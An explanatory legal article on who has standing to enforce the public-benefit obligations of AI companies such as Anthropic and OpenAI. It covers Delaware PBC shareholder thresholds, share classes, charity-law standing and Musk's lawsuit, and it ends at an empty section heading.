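# Enforcing public-benefit obligations in AI companies: who can sue, and whether shareholder suits can reach future harms

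## What do AI companies owe the public, and what does standing mean?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both taken investors' money and promised in their founding documents to develop advanced artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity. These commitments can conflict. If a company's directors neglected humanity for the sake of profit, someone would have to take them to court, and that person would need *standing*, the legal right to bring a particular claim. Most of the people the promise concerns don't have it. Some shareholders do, but shareholder lawsuits developed to repair investors' losses, and a dangerous AI system would mainly hurt people who own no shares, through accidents or attacks that have not happened yet.

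Most of the relevant law is Delaware's, because both businesses incorporated there, though California and US federal law provide some other ways to enforce these obligations. What directors owe, and to whom, depends first on the company's legal form.

### Three legal forms

Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google, are ordinary for-profit corporations. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which runs the business or supervises the managers who run it. The directors owe their duties "to the corporation and its stockholders", according to *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law.

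A public-spirited mission statement does not change this. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, says its mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) finds this aspiration remarkably similar to those of OpenAI and Anthropic. But Alphabet is the only one of the three with a traditional corporate form, and someone who thinks Google has betrayed its mission has no obvious legal claim. Similarly, Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the words were not legally binding, as Barbara Ortutay of the Associated Press recalled in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

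Delaware courts treat it as a basic principle that directors of an ordinary corporation serve its stockholders as investors in that one company. A Meta shareholder argued in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* that prudent investors diversify, so directors should be accountable for profits earned at the expense of the wider economy. The court rejected this argument but added that Delaware's model is flexible enough to accommodate companies that want something different.

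The public benefit corporation (PBC) is one such arrangement. It is a for-profit company with shareholders, but its charter names a public benefit that the directors must weigh alongside the shareholders' financial interests. More than 40 states have some version of the form. People often confuse it with the "B Corp" label. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* explains that this label is a certificate the nonprofit B Lab awards to companies of any legal type that meet its standards. The center could confirm close to 7,000 benefit corporations in the United States. Few are publicly traded, and those that are, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI.

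Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC). In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, the company states its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". On November 20, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, so almost anyone with a brokerage account can now become a shareholder. These shareholders can't vote the board out, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. An outside shareholder who dislikes what the board is doing can sell the shares, complain, or try to sue.

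OpenAI consists of a business, OpenAI Group, which has been a PBC since October 2025, and the nonprofit that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation. A nonprofit, the third legal form, has no shareholders, and its directors must use its assets for the purpose in its charter. The Foundation's articles of incorporation, quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, give its purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", as opposed to "the private gain of any person". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, loosely means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) OpenAI's *Our structure* gives both organizations the same mission. The Foundation held only 26% of OpenAI Group's stock when the restructuring closed, slightly less than Microsoft, but it appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. OpenAI Group is not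 on a stock exchange, and Revell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* that Altman, its chief executive, has ruled out a listing that year.

The exact place where a mission appears matters a good deal. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the mission statement in OpenAI's nine annual tax filings, the last of which removed every reference to safety. That is informative about the organization's priorities, but a tax form mostly describes a purpose to the authorities. A court asking what the directors had to do would start from the charter. For OpenAI Group that document does name the nonprofit's mission as the company's public benefit, as Not For Private Gain's *November Update* records. (Not For Private Gain is a campaign that opposed the restructuring.)

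A company can also give up its benefit-corporation status. Elon Musk's xAI incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, with the stated aim of a "material positive impact on society and the environment" (The Decoder, *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*). It dropped the status in May 2024 without announcing it, and the change came to light only the following year, when CNBC found it in Nevada's records (MediaPost, *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*). xAI was therefore no longer a benefit corporation when it merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 (Semafor, *OpenAI files to go public in major test of AI investment boom*).

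### What Delaware's statute requires

The central duty of a PBC's directors takes up one sentence. Under section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the board must run the company "in a manner that balances" three things:

- the pecuniary (that is, financial) interests of the stockholders;
- the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the specific public benefit in the charter.

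Section 362(a), which defines the form, repeats the list and adds that a PBC should "operate in a responsible and sustainable manner". Section 362(b) loosely defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on some group or interest other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders.

Neither section ranks the three, gives them weights, or provides a tie-breaker. Suppose that holding back a model for three months would cost $1 billion in sales and somewhat lower the chance that someone uses it to attack a power grid. As far as the text goes, a board that carefully considers both the lost sales and the risk has complied whether it holds the model back or releases it.

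The companies' own descriptions don't all match this. Anthropic accurately told prospective investors that it is "required to balance" the three interests. An older Anthropic page, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, refers to "legal latitude" and calls balancing "legally permissible". This understates the duty, because the statute uses "shall", but it fairly describes how much freedom the directors have once they start weighing. OpenAI's page overstates the duty by claiming that a PBC "is required to advance its stated mission". Section 365(a) requires the board to weigh the mission, and the board may sometimes decide that something else matters more.

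OpenAI Group's 2025 restructuring is decent evidence that section 365(a) does not put the mission first. As part of it, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. They would not have needed to negotiate this requirement if the statute already imposed it.

"The long-term benefit of humanity" can also justify nearly any decision. A board could cite it to delay a model because of the danger, or to release the model because it may help cure diseases. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that many people in Silicon Valley really do think their work is for the good of humanity. If she's right, directors could sincerely believe that releasing a risky product serves the mission, and record the decision that way.

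The balancing duty has some effect, mostly by protecting directors who want to turn money down. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Its directors might have thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, but in Gadinis's view the price was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders. A PBC's board could have weighed the public's interest as well. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, says OpenAI and Anthropic gave their boards "outsized discretion" for this sort of reason. It argues that both companies will probably drift toward profit anyway, because employees and big technology partners with a stake in future profits will push them there. Discretion helps a board that wants to resist such pressure,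 but it gives outsiders very little basis for challenging a board that gives in.

### The vocabulary of a shareholder suit

A *fiduciary duty* is the obligation of someone who manages other people's affairs to act in their interest rather than her own. Delaware law divides directors' fiduciary duties into loyalty and care. A director breaches the duty of loyalty by steering a data-center contract to a firm she secretly owns, and the duty of care by approving a merger without reading the terms. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles, includes the line "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but the term does not have its legal meaning there. Under section 365(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a director of a public benefit corporation (PBC) owes no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit.

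Shareholders can sue directors in two ways. In a *derivative suit*, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company rather than to the shareholder. Disney's shareholders brought a derivative suit over the hiring and pay of the company's president, Michael Ovitz. In a *direct suit*, a shareholder sues over a wrong done to shareholders themselves, such as a board denying them a vote that the charter gives them.

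Under the *business judgment rule*, courts do not second-guess directors who made an informed decision in good faith and without a personal interest in it. Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* describes a New York case in which the court cleared American Express's directors, who had passed up a tax benefit worth $80 million in today's money for no convincing advantage. The same rule defeated the Disney shareholders. Mondaq's *The Disney Decision* reports that, after a 37-day trial, the judge found for the directors on every count. He held that even a board that falls "significantly short of the best practices of ideal corporate governance" keeps the rule's protection if it acted honestly and on an informed basis.

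Directors can have a duty of care and still almost never pay for carelessness. Delaware judges explain this by separating the standard of conduct, meaning what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, meaning how closely a court will look at whether they did it. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* excerpts *In re Trados*, a 2013 decision that makes this distinction. The balancing duty in section 365(a) is a fairly demanding standard of conduct on its face, but the standard of review is much more lenient.

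An *injunction* is a court order to do something or stop doing it. For example, a judge might bar a company from completing a merger until its shareholders have seen figures it had omitted. An injunction is the relevant remedy for anyone worried about a catastrophe, since an award of money comes after the damage.

### Four questions for any claim

Arguments about whether someone "can sue" an AI company tend to run four questions together:

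1. May this person bring this claim?
2. Did the directors breach a duty?
3. Can the plaintiff show harm?
4. What can the court order?

A claim can fail on any one of the four questions, even if it does well on the others. For example, a breach may be flagrant and still have no eligible plaintiff. The questions overlap somewhat. In federal court, harm is part of standing, because a plaintiff must show an *injury in fact*, a concrete harm that has happened or is about to happen.

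In a hypothetical case, a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) listed on a stock exchange has a new model ready. Its safety team writes to the board that the model is too helpful to someone designing a pathogen, and asks for three more months. A competitor has just released a similar model, and the board votes to release its own the following week.

Something like the first half of this scenario has already happened, but without the imagined board's refusal. Zico Kolter chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay the company's releases. During the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Kolter testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026).

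Under Delaware law, only stockholders whose holdings meet a minimum size can sue to enforce the balancing duty. The researcher who wrote the memo can't, and neither can a user of the model or a person living near a laboratory where someone might misuse it. A large pension fund would probably qualify, so this example uses one as the plaintiff.

The fund must then show a breach, which depends more on how the board made its decision than on how dangerous the model is. If the directors read the memo, questioned the people who wrote it and decided that three months of lost sales outweighed the risk, they balanced the competing interests. The PBC safe harbor protects such an informed and disinterested decision unless no sensible person would approve it. If the chief executive kept the memo from the directors, or a director had a private stake in a customer waiting for the release, the fund has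 a basis for claiming a breach. The claim also depends on the company's legal form. At Alphabet, the fund would have to argue that the release was disloyal or careless toward the company and its stockholders. At OpenAI Group, directors must consider only the mission on safety issues, so weighing the lost sales at all would be a breach, though who could challenge it is a separate question.

The imagined case looks weakest on harm. A week after the release, nothing has gone wrong, subscriptions and the share price have risen, and neither the company nor the fund has lost money. The people at risk are not parties to the lawsuit, and most of them don't know they are at risk. If an attack does happen and the company faces huge claims, there will be a corporate loss to sue over, but the lawsuit will come too late to prevent the attack.

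Damages in a derivative suit would go to the company that released the model, which would not protect anyone from a pathogen. An injunction could take the model offline if it runs only on the company's own servers. If the company has published the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, people will have copied them and no court order will retrieve the copies. A judge might instead order the directors to consider the memo and vote again, but they might well vote the same way.

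## Which shareholders may sue to enforce a public benefit?

The pension fund in the example could sue because it owned enough stock. The amount required depends heavily on whether the company's shares trade on a stock exchange. A plaintiff needs $2 million of stock at Anthropic, which is listed, and roughly $17 billion at OpenAI, which is not.

### The ownership threshold

Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, shareholders suing to enforce the balancing duty must own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day the suit begins. If the company is listed on a national securities exchange, they need 2% or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less. Shareholders can pool their holdings, so forty people who each own $50,000 of a listed company's stock would qualify.

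Two percent of a company is worth less than $2 million only if the company is worth less than $100 million, so every larger listed company has the same $2 million threshold. At an unlisted company, the threshold grows with the company's value. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, while still unlisted, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. AP's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion based on that price. O'Brien's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion.

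| Company | Value | 2% of the company | Stock a plaintiff needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, unlisted (May 2026) | $965 billion | $19.3 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic, listed (November 2026) | $1.5 trillion | $30 billion | $2 million |
| OpenAI, unlisted (June 2026) | $852 billion | $17 billion | $17 billion |
| A small listed company | $60 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

At Anthropic's May valuation, $2 million would have been about 0.0002% of the company. At the offering price, it is about 0.00013%, or 24,097 shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports a closing price of $88.91 on November 20, at which $2 million equals 22,495 shares.

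A shareholder needs more shares to sue when the stock price falls. If news of a dangerous release halved Anthropic's stock price, a shareholder would need twice as many shares to sue over it. But Section 367's ownership requirement applies only on the filing date, so a later fall in the price should not end the suit.

### How the 2020 amendment closed a gap

Delaware created the PBC in 2013 with a looser version of this rule. The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) has the original wording, under which holders above the threshold "may maintain a derivative lawsuit" to enforce the balancing duty. This wording did not expressly forbid any other suit, so a holder of ten shares could at least argue that she could still sue directly.

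The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2020), which the governor signed on July 16, 2020, changed section 367 to prohibit plaintiffs below the threshold from bringing any action to enforce the balancing duty, "including any individual, derivative or any other type of action". They can no longer avoid the threshold by calling the suit direct or by seeking an injunction instead of money.

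The bar covers only suits to enforce section 365(a). Someone with a single share can still sue over a director's secret profit from a contract, or over a vote that the charter promised and the board withheld. A small shareholder could probably also sue if the company never produced the benefit report that section 366 requires, because section 367 does not mention section 366.

Small shareholders may have a similar way to sue at OpenAI Group, whose directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues. They could argue that this requirement forbids balancing, so section 367, which covers only suits to enforce the balancing duty, doesn't apply. That seems a fair reading of the words. But the argument is untested, and a court might well treat the suit as a balancing claim anyway.

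### Who has enough stock at Anthropic?

Before the listing, even a co-founder could not have met the 2% test alone. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the seven co-founders own about 240 million ordinary shares each and that a block of 846.8 million shares makes up about 5% of the company, which implies that each founder has around 1.4%. Now a pension fund, a charitable foundation or a wealthy individual can qualify, and so can an employee who has accumulated $2 million of ordinary stock. An advocacy group could qualify by buying $2 million of stock. It could sell the shares later, but it would bear the risk that the price falls.

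The shareholders with the most money at stake are mostly poor candidates to sue. Alongside the public offering, seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid about $26 billion for shares. Each company's stake is well above the $2 million threshold, but several of them also sell Anthropic the equipment or computing power it runs on. Broadcom, for example, bought about $1 billion of stock, and Zinner reports that Broadcom also supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and has offered financing to help pay for it. A supplier in that position has little reason to ask a court to slow down its customer.

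The 846.8 million shares in Lichtenberg's report belong to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund and are worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the fund may make large donations to nonprofits or distribute money directly to groups of people. But it also describes the fund as an LLC wholly owned by Anthropic. Anyone who decided to sue on the fund's behalf would presumably answer, ultimately, to the directors they were suing, so it is hard to see the fund as an independent enforcer.

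The low threshold also helps shareholders who think the company is too cautious. A hedge fund with $2 million of stock could sue the directors for holding back a model, arguing that they gave too little weight to stockholders' financial interests. The PBC safe harbor would usually protect the directors in either case. Still, far more investors want a higher share price than want a slower release, and section 367 treats both groups the same.

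### Who has enough stock at OpenAI?

The full 2% applies to OpenAI until it lists, which it had not done by early December 2026. It filed confidentially for a share sale in June but told O'Brien that "it may be a while" because some of its plans are easier to carry out as a private company. In November, an analyst in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why OpenAI's IPO Is Likely Slipping Into 2027* (2026) argued that it should wait until 2027.

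The OpenAI Foundation, which held a 26% stake after the restructuring, is the plaintiff whose purpose best fits such a suit. It also has the least need to sue, because it could replace directors it had lost confidence in within days, while a lawsuit could take years. The greater worry is that the Foundation may not want to do either. Nearly the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring closed, and they are unlikely to authorize a suit against themselves. The Foundation also depends on the value of its OpenAI stock to fund charitable work.

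Microsoft held a slightly larger stake than the Foundation. It sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud business, so if it challenged the board's balancing, it would most likely complain that the board had given up too much revenue. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, reported a stake of about 11% at the end of 2025 and has an investor's interest in growth. Amazon and Nvidia promised tens of billions of dollars in early 2026 and may also hold enough to sue, but both sell OpenAI computing power or chips.

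Smaller shareholders could still sue as a coalition. OpenAI's current and former employees probably own well over 2% between them, and some have publicly criticized the company. But a coalition would need about $17 billion of stock, held by people whose wealth is tied up in the company and many of whom still work there. If OpenAI listed its shares at the same valuation, the requirement would fall to $2 million. A listing would therefore allow many more shareholders to enforce the balancing duty, although people usually expect it to push a company toward profit.

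### Could the trust or the founders' company sue?

In its S-1, Anthropic sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
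| F | A company owned by the co-founders | 50.1% on most matters, including the remaining directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Class T and Class F consist of one share each. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the holders of these two shares can together elect every director. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes generally follow the pattern of the Class A votes. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg, while Class T has no expiration date.

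A court would probably find that neither holder's share qualifies under section 367, though this is an inference, since no court has considered shares like these. The 2% test counts shares rather than votes, so one share out of roughly 18 billion falls far short, even if it carries most of the voting power. The $2 million test is less clear. A founder could argue that someone would pay more than $2 million for the Class F share because it gives control of a company worth $1.5 trillion. But "market value" normally means a price that buyers and sellers would set, and there is no ordinary market for a share that carries no right to dividends or sale proceeds and is designed to stay with one holder.

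This hardly matters for the founders, because their Class A shares far exceed the minimum. It matters more for the trust, which probably holds only its one share. The trust could meet the requirement by suing together with a shareholder who owns $2 million of Class A stock, since section 367 lets plaintiffs combine their holdings.

The trustees would rarely want to sue, because they can remove the directors they elect, which is a much stronger tool than a lawsuit about how those directors weighed a decision. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will gain full control only once enough founders leave.

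If the trustees fail to act, no beneficiary can take them to court, because the LTBT is a purpose trust, which serves a goal and has no named beneficiaries. Instead, the trust agreement can reportedly be enforced by Anthropic and by groups of stockholders who have held a sufficient percentage of the company for a sufficient time. Which stockholders qualify depends on that percentage and period, but the agreement was not public in early October 2026, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

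A suit under the trust agreement would target the trustees, so section 367 should not apply to it. In a possible example from the post by loops, one of the four board seats that the trust fills had been empty since a director resigned in May, and qualifying stockholders might have asked a court to make the trustees appoint someone. But the stockholders most likely to qualify are large, long-standing investors, who have good reason to insist that the trustees follow the agreement but less reason to insist that they put humanity ahead of returns.

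### Owning shares at the right time

The ordinary conditions for a derivative suit still apply under section 367. Section 327 of Delaware's corporation law requires the plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the decision she challenges, or to have received it from someone who owned it then by operation of law, for example by inheritance. Delaware courts also expect her to remain a shareholder throughout the case.

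People who first bought Anthropic stock in November 2026 can't bring a derivative suit over a model it released that June, but investors and employees who already held stock at the time of the release can. An advocacy group that buys $2 million of shares after reading about a reckless release can't sue over that release either, though it could sue over the next one.

Section 327 requires a plaintiff to have owned stock when the board acted, and one share is enough, while Section 367 requires her to own $2 million of stock when she files. As the two sections are worded, a group could buy a single Anthropic share now for less than $100 and buy the rest only after the board made a decision the group wanted to challenge.

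### Asking the board first

A derivative claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to pursue it. Delaware therefore requires a shareholder either to ask the directors to sue, which is called making a *demand*, or to explain in detail why asking would be futile. Making a demand usually fails because the board can refuse, and the business judgment rule protects the refusal. The shareholder also gives up the argument that the directors were too compromised to decide. So most plaintiffs skip the demand and try to persuade the court that it would have been futile.

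The test comes from *United Food and Commercial Workers v. Zuckerberg*, a 2021 decision of the Delaware Supreme Court about a plan to reorganize Facebook's stock. The court looks at each director separately and asks:

- whether the director personally gained something significant from the alleged misconduct;
- whether the director faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it;
- whether the director lacks independence from somebody who gained or faces liability in that way.

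If the answer to any of these is yes for at least half of the board, the court excuses the demand.

A claim that directors struck the wrong balance would have difficulty meeting this test. Suppose a shareholder alleges that Dario and Daniela Amodei, who sit on Anthropic's board, approved a hasty release because it would raise the price of their stock. Each owns about $20 billion of stock at the offering price. Under Section 365(c), a director's stock ownership does not by itself create a conflict over a balancing decision, unless it would have done so at an ordinary corporation. The shareholder would need a more specific conflict, such as a director's private stake in a customer that was waiting for the model.

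Liability is no easier to show, because under the same subsection, directors without a conflict who fail to balance properly have not been disloyal or acted in bad faith unless the charter says otherwise. If the charter also has an exculpation clause, they would owe no damages, so it is hard to argue that fear of liability would distort their judgment about whether the company should sue.

Anthropic's structure makes the shareholder's task harder still. In the October count by loops, the board had seven seats, one of them empty, and the trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors. The plaintiff has to disqualify three of those six. The Amodeis would be the natural targets, but the plaintiff would still need a third director, and people chosen by financially disinterested trustees are less likely to have obvious ties to management. Independent directors are probably good for the mission,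 but they also make it more likely that the board will keep control of any claim about it.

A direct suit would avoid both the demand requirement and section 327. Section 367 refers to "individual" actions, which suggests that the legislature thought a balancing claim could be direct. Delaware courts decide whether a claim is direct or derivative by asking who suffered the harm and who would benefit from the remedy. A shareholder who wanted only an injunction could argue that the directors owed the duty to balance to her personally, and that the company would receive nothing from the injunction. The directors would have the more conventional argument that a badly balanced decision affects every shareholder equally, through the company, which is the usual sign of a derivative claim.

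### Finding out what the board knew

Most of the details a plaintiff needs about what the directors read and who had a private interest are inside the company. Unlike ordinary corporations, PBCs are required by section 366 to send their stockholders a statement, at least every two years, on how they have promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people they affect. The statement must give the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company met those objectives.

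The board chooses both the objectives and the standards. An AI company could make publishing safety research its objective, count the papers, and report success without mentioning a release that its safety staff opposed. The statute does not require the company to use an outside auditor or publish the report, though a company can commit itself to either in its charter or bylaws. The report can still help a plaintiff if the board has adopted a definite standard, such as completing outside tests before every release. If the company then skips the tests, the plaintiff can compare its conduct with the standard in its own report.

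For anything more, shareholders rely on section 220, which lets them inspect a corporation's books and records for a proper purpose. Owning one share is enough. A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing must show a credible basis for suspecting it, which is a low standard but requires more than a hunch.

In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the records a shareholder can get. The amended section defines books and records as a list that includes the charter, the bylaws, minutes of board and committee meetings, materials given to the board, and directors' independence questionnaires. Emails between executives are generally not on the list. A court can order other specific records only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that they are necessary and essential to her purpose.

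This has a perverse result in the pathogen memo example. If the safety team's memo reached the directors, it counts as material given to the board, and the pension fund can probably obtain it. But the memo would then show that the directors were informed, which helps their defense. If the chief executive kept the memo from them, the fund has a much better claim, but the memo is not on the list. The fund would have to learn of it some other way, perhaps from an employee or a news report, before it could persuade a court to order its release.

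### How Texas differs

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026) reported in June that, before Anthropic's and OpenAI's share sales, shareholder advocates wanted both companies to avoid Texas, where Musk's SpaceX had moved its incorporation and used the state's corporate law to change its governance. Kyle Seeley, head of stewardship at the New York State Common Retirement Fund, said that staying out of Texas would address many of the concerns about the offerings.

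A Texas statute of May 2025 lets a listed corporation set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of its shares, for plaintiffs in a derivative suit. Tesla, another of Musk's companies, adopted the full 3% within days. At a company worth $1.5 trillion, 3% is $45 billion, or 22,500 times the $2 million threshold Delaware sets for a balancing claim at a listed company. A Texas corporation can also apply its minimum to derivative suits over a director's theft or self-dealing. In Delaware, a shareholder with one share can still bring those suits, because Section 367 restricts only suits about balancing.

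The states differ on arbitration too. Section 115 of Delaware's corporation law prevents a charter or bylaw from barring claims about directors' duties from the state's courts, so a company can't use those documents to send every such claim to arbitration. Texas does not have as clear a ban. Arbitration would matter even if the arbitrators were fair, because hearings are usually private and decisions do not bind later tribunals, so arbitrated claims would not add to the few precedents on the balancing duty.

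Anthropic's shareholders can rely on the $2 million threshold only while the company stays incorporated in Delaware. A company can usually reincorporate elsewhere if its board and a majority of the stockholder vote approve. Unless Anthropic's charter also requires another class's approval, the founders' company could win that vote alone, and outside shareholders could not stop a move that would take away their ability to sue.

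## Can donors, employees, users or the public sue over a broken mission?

People who own no shares in a PBC can't sue its directors for neglecting the public benefit, even if the company promised to help them. Their prospects against a nonprofit are slightly better, because charity law lets a few private people enforce a charitable purpose. Elon Musk relied on that law when he sued OpenAI as one of its early donors. The case went to a jury in 2026, and he lost because he waited too long to sue.

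### Why a PBC's beneficiaries can't sue

A PBC's directors must weigh the interests of the people their company affects, but under section 365(b) of the Delaware Code they owe those people no duty on account of those interests. Suppose an AI model could help someone shut down a hospital's computers. The developer's board must consider the patients' interests, but it owes that duty to the company and its stockholders, so a patient can't sue the board for ignoring hers. Section 367 would also bar her suit unless she owned enough stock.

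The exclusion covers only duties that come from being a PBC. An employee can still sue over a broken contract, and a user can sue over an injury. When Musk's case ended, OpenAI was already defending dozens of lawsuits on subjects ranging from intellectual property to a wrongful death, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. Those plaintiffs have to show that OpenAI wronged them in particular, whether or not it also neglected its mission to benefit humanity.

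The statute gives no reason for barring everyone else from suing, but the usual explanation is a fear of endless and conflicting suits. Anthropic's stated purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity, and everyone has an interest in that. If that interest were enough to sue, a cancer patient could sue because the company held back a model that speeds up drug research, and a biosecurity researcher could sue because it released the same model. The directors could not satisfy both and would face a lawsuit either way. Some plaintiffs would sue mainly to extract a settlement, and investors might avoid PBCs altogether.

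The intended beneficiaries of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have no enforcer of their own and depend on large shareholders, who mostly have other priorities. Greg Curtis runs the Holdfast Collective, the nonprofit shareholder of the clothing company Patagonia, which is a PBC. He told Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, that the form can slip into "greenwashing completely" because boards have so much leeway in running the business and reporting on their own success.

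The drafters' worry is a good reason not to let everybody sue, but a much weaker reason to bar every beneficiary and representative from suing. Charities also have many beneficiaries who disagree with each other, and charity law deals with this by limiting who may sue to a short list of people.

### Who may enforce a charitable purpose

Under the traditional rule, the state attorney general enforces charitable purposes on the public's behalf. Someone who merely hopes to benefit from a charity can't sue it for straying from its purpose.

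California loosened this rule in 1964, when its Supreme Court decided *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*. The court allowed a minority of a college's trustees to sue over a plan to turn it from an osteopathic school into a conventional medical school. The judge in Musk's case explained in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (available on FindLaw) that the *Holt* court saw practical problems with relying on the attorney general alone. The *Holt* court also wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits, but it mainly feared such suits from the general public, whereas trustees are few and already responsible for the charity.

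Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code now lists the people who may sue over a breach of *charitable trust*, meaning the misuse of property that a charity holds for a particular charitable purpose. They are:

- the nonprofit itself, or a member suing on its behalf;
- its directors and officers;
- anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, or a right to get them back if the charity breaks a condition;
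- the attorney general, or a private person whom the attorney general authorizes to sue, called a *relator*.

Courts have also let people with a "special interest" in the trust sue, but whether donors have one is contested. Judges often consult the Restatement of Trusts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law. The 1959 edition said that a donor could not sue merely for having created the trust. The current edition, from 2012, says that she can. California courts had already moved in this direction in 2005, when one let a donor sue in *L.B. Research v. UCLA Foundation*. The donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery and complained that the university never hired a qualified person to fill it.

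A donor can enforce only a gift made for a specific purpose. If she gives a hospital money for research on a particular disease, for example, the hospital holds it in trust for that research, whereas it can use an unrestricted gift as it likes within its mission.

Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit incorporated, also gives its attorney general the main role in enforcement. Members of a Delaware nonprofit can sue on its behalf, much as stockholders can, though at many nonprofits the only members are the directors. A donor who kept no rights in the gift probably has a weaker position in Delaware than in California, because courts that follow the traditional rule do not let such donors sue.

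| Who wants to sue | Over a Delaware PBC's balancing | Over a charitable trust, under California law |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder with enough stock | Yes | Charities have no shareholders |
| Director or officer | Only with enough stock | Yes |
| Member of the nonprofit | PBCs have no members | Yes, on its behalf |
| Donor | Only with enough stock | Probably, if the gift had a specific purpose |
| Employee | Only with enough stock | No |
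| User or member of the public | Only with enough stock | No, unless the attorney general authorizes it |

Employees have little ability to sue under either set of rules, although they often know the most about what a laboratory is doing. Some former OpenAI employees tried to influence the Musk case through an *amicus* brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party. According to Latsonas, they urged the court to take the limits of the nonprofit form seriously. A judge may find such a brief persuasive, but the people who file it can't demand documents, seek an order or appeal. Members of the public have looked for ways around charity law. The nonprofits that sued five AI developers in November 2026 relied instead on California's laws against unfair business practices.

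### Musk's gifts and his complaint

Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015 and gave it about $38 million, though an earlier court order put the figure at more than $44 million. His contributions included quarterly payments of $5 million, which ended in 2017, and $12.7 million in office rent, which he paid until September 2020.

Elon Musk never signed a gift agreement with OpenAI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) lists the emails he offered as evidence of the terms of his donations. In one from June 2015, Sam Altman described a nonprofit that would work "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." In September 2017, when his co-founders were considering a for-profit structure, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they firmly committed to the nonprofit. Altman replied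 that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, also reassured Musk, but wrote in his private notes that if OpenAI became a benefit corporation three months later, "then it was a lie".

In August 2024, Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, and he added Microsoft that November. By then the complaint contained 26 claims, including fraud, racketeering and antitrust violations. Musk's AI company, xAI, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member who had also worked for him, had joined as plaintiffs. The central claim was breach of charitable trust. Musk said he had given money for an open-source nonprofit, and that the defendants had used it to build a closed, for-profit business.

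### What the judge decided before the trial

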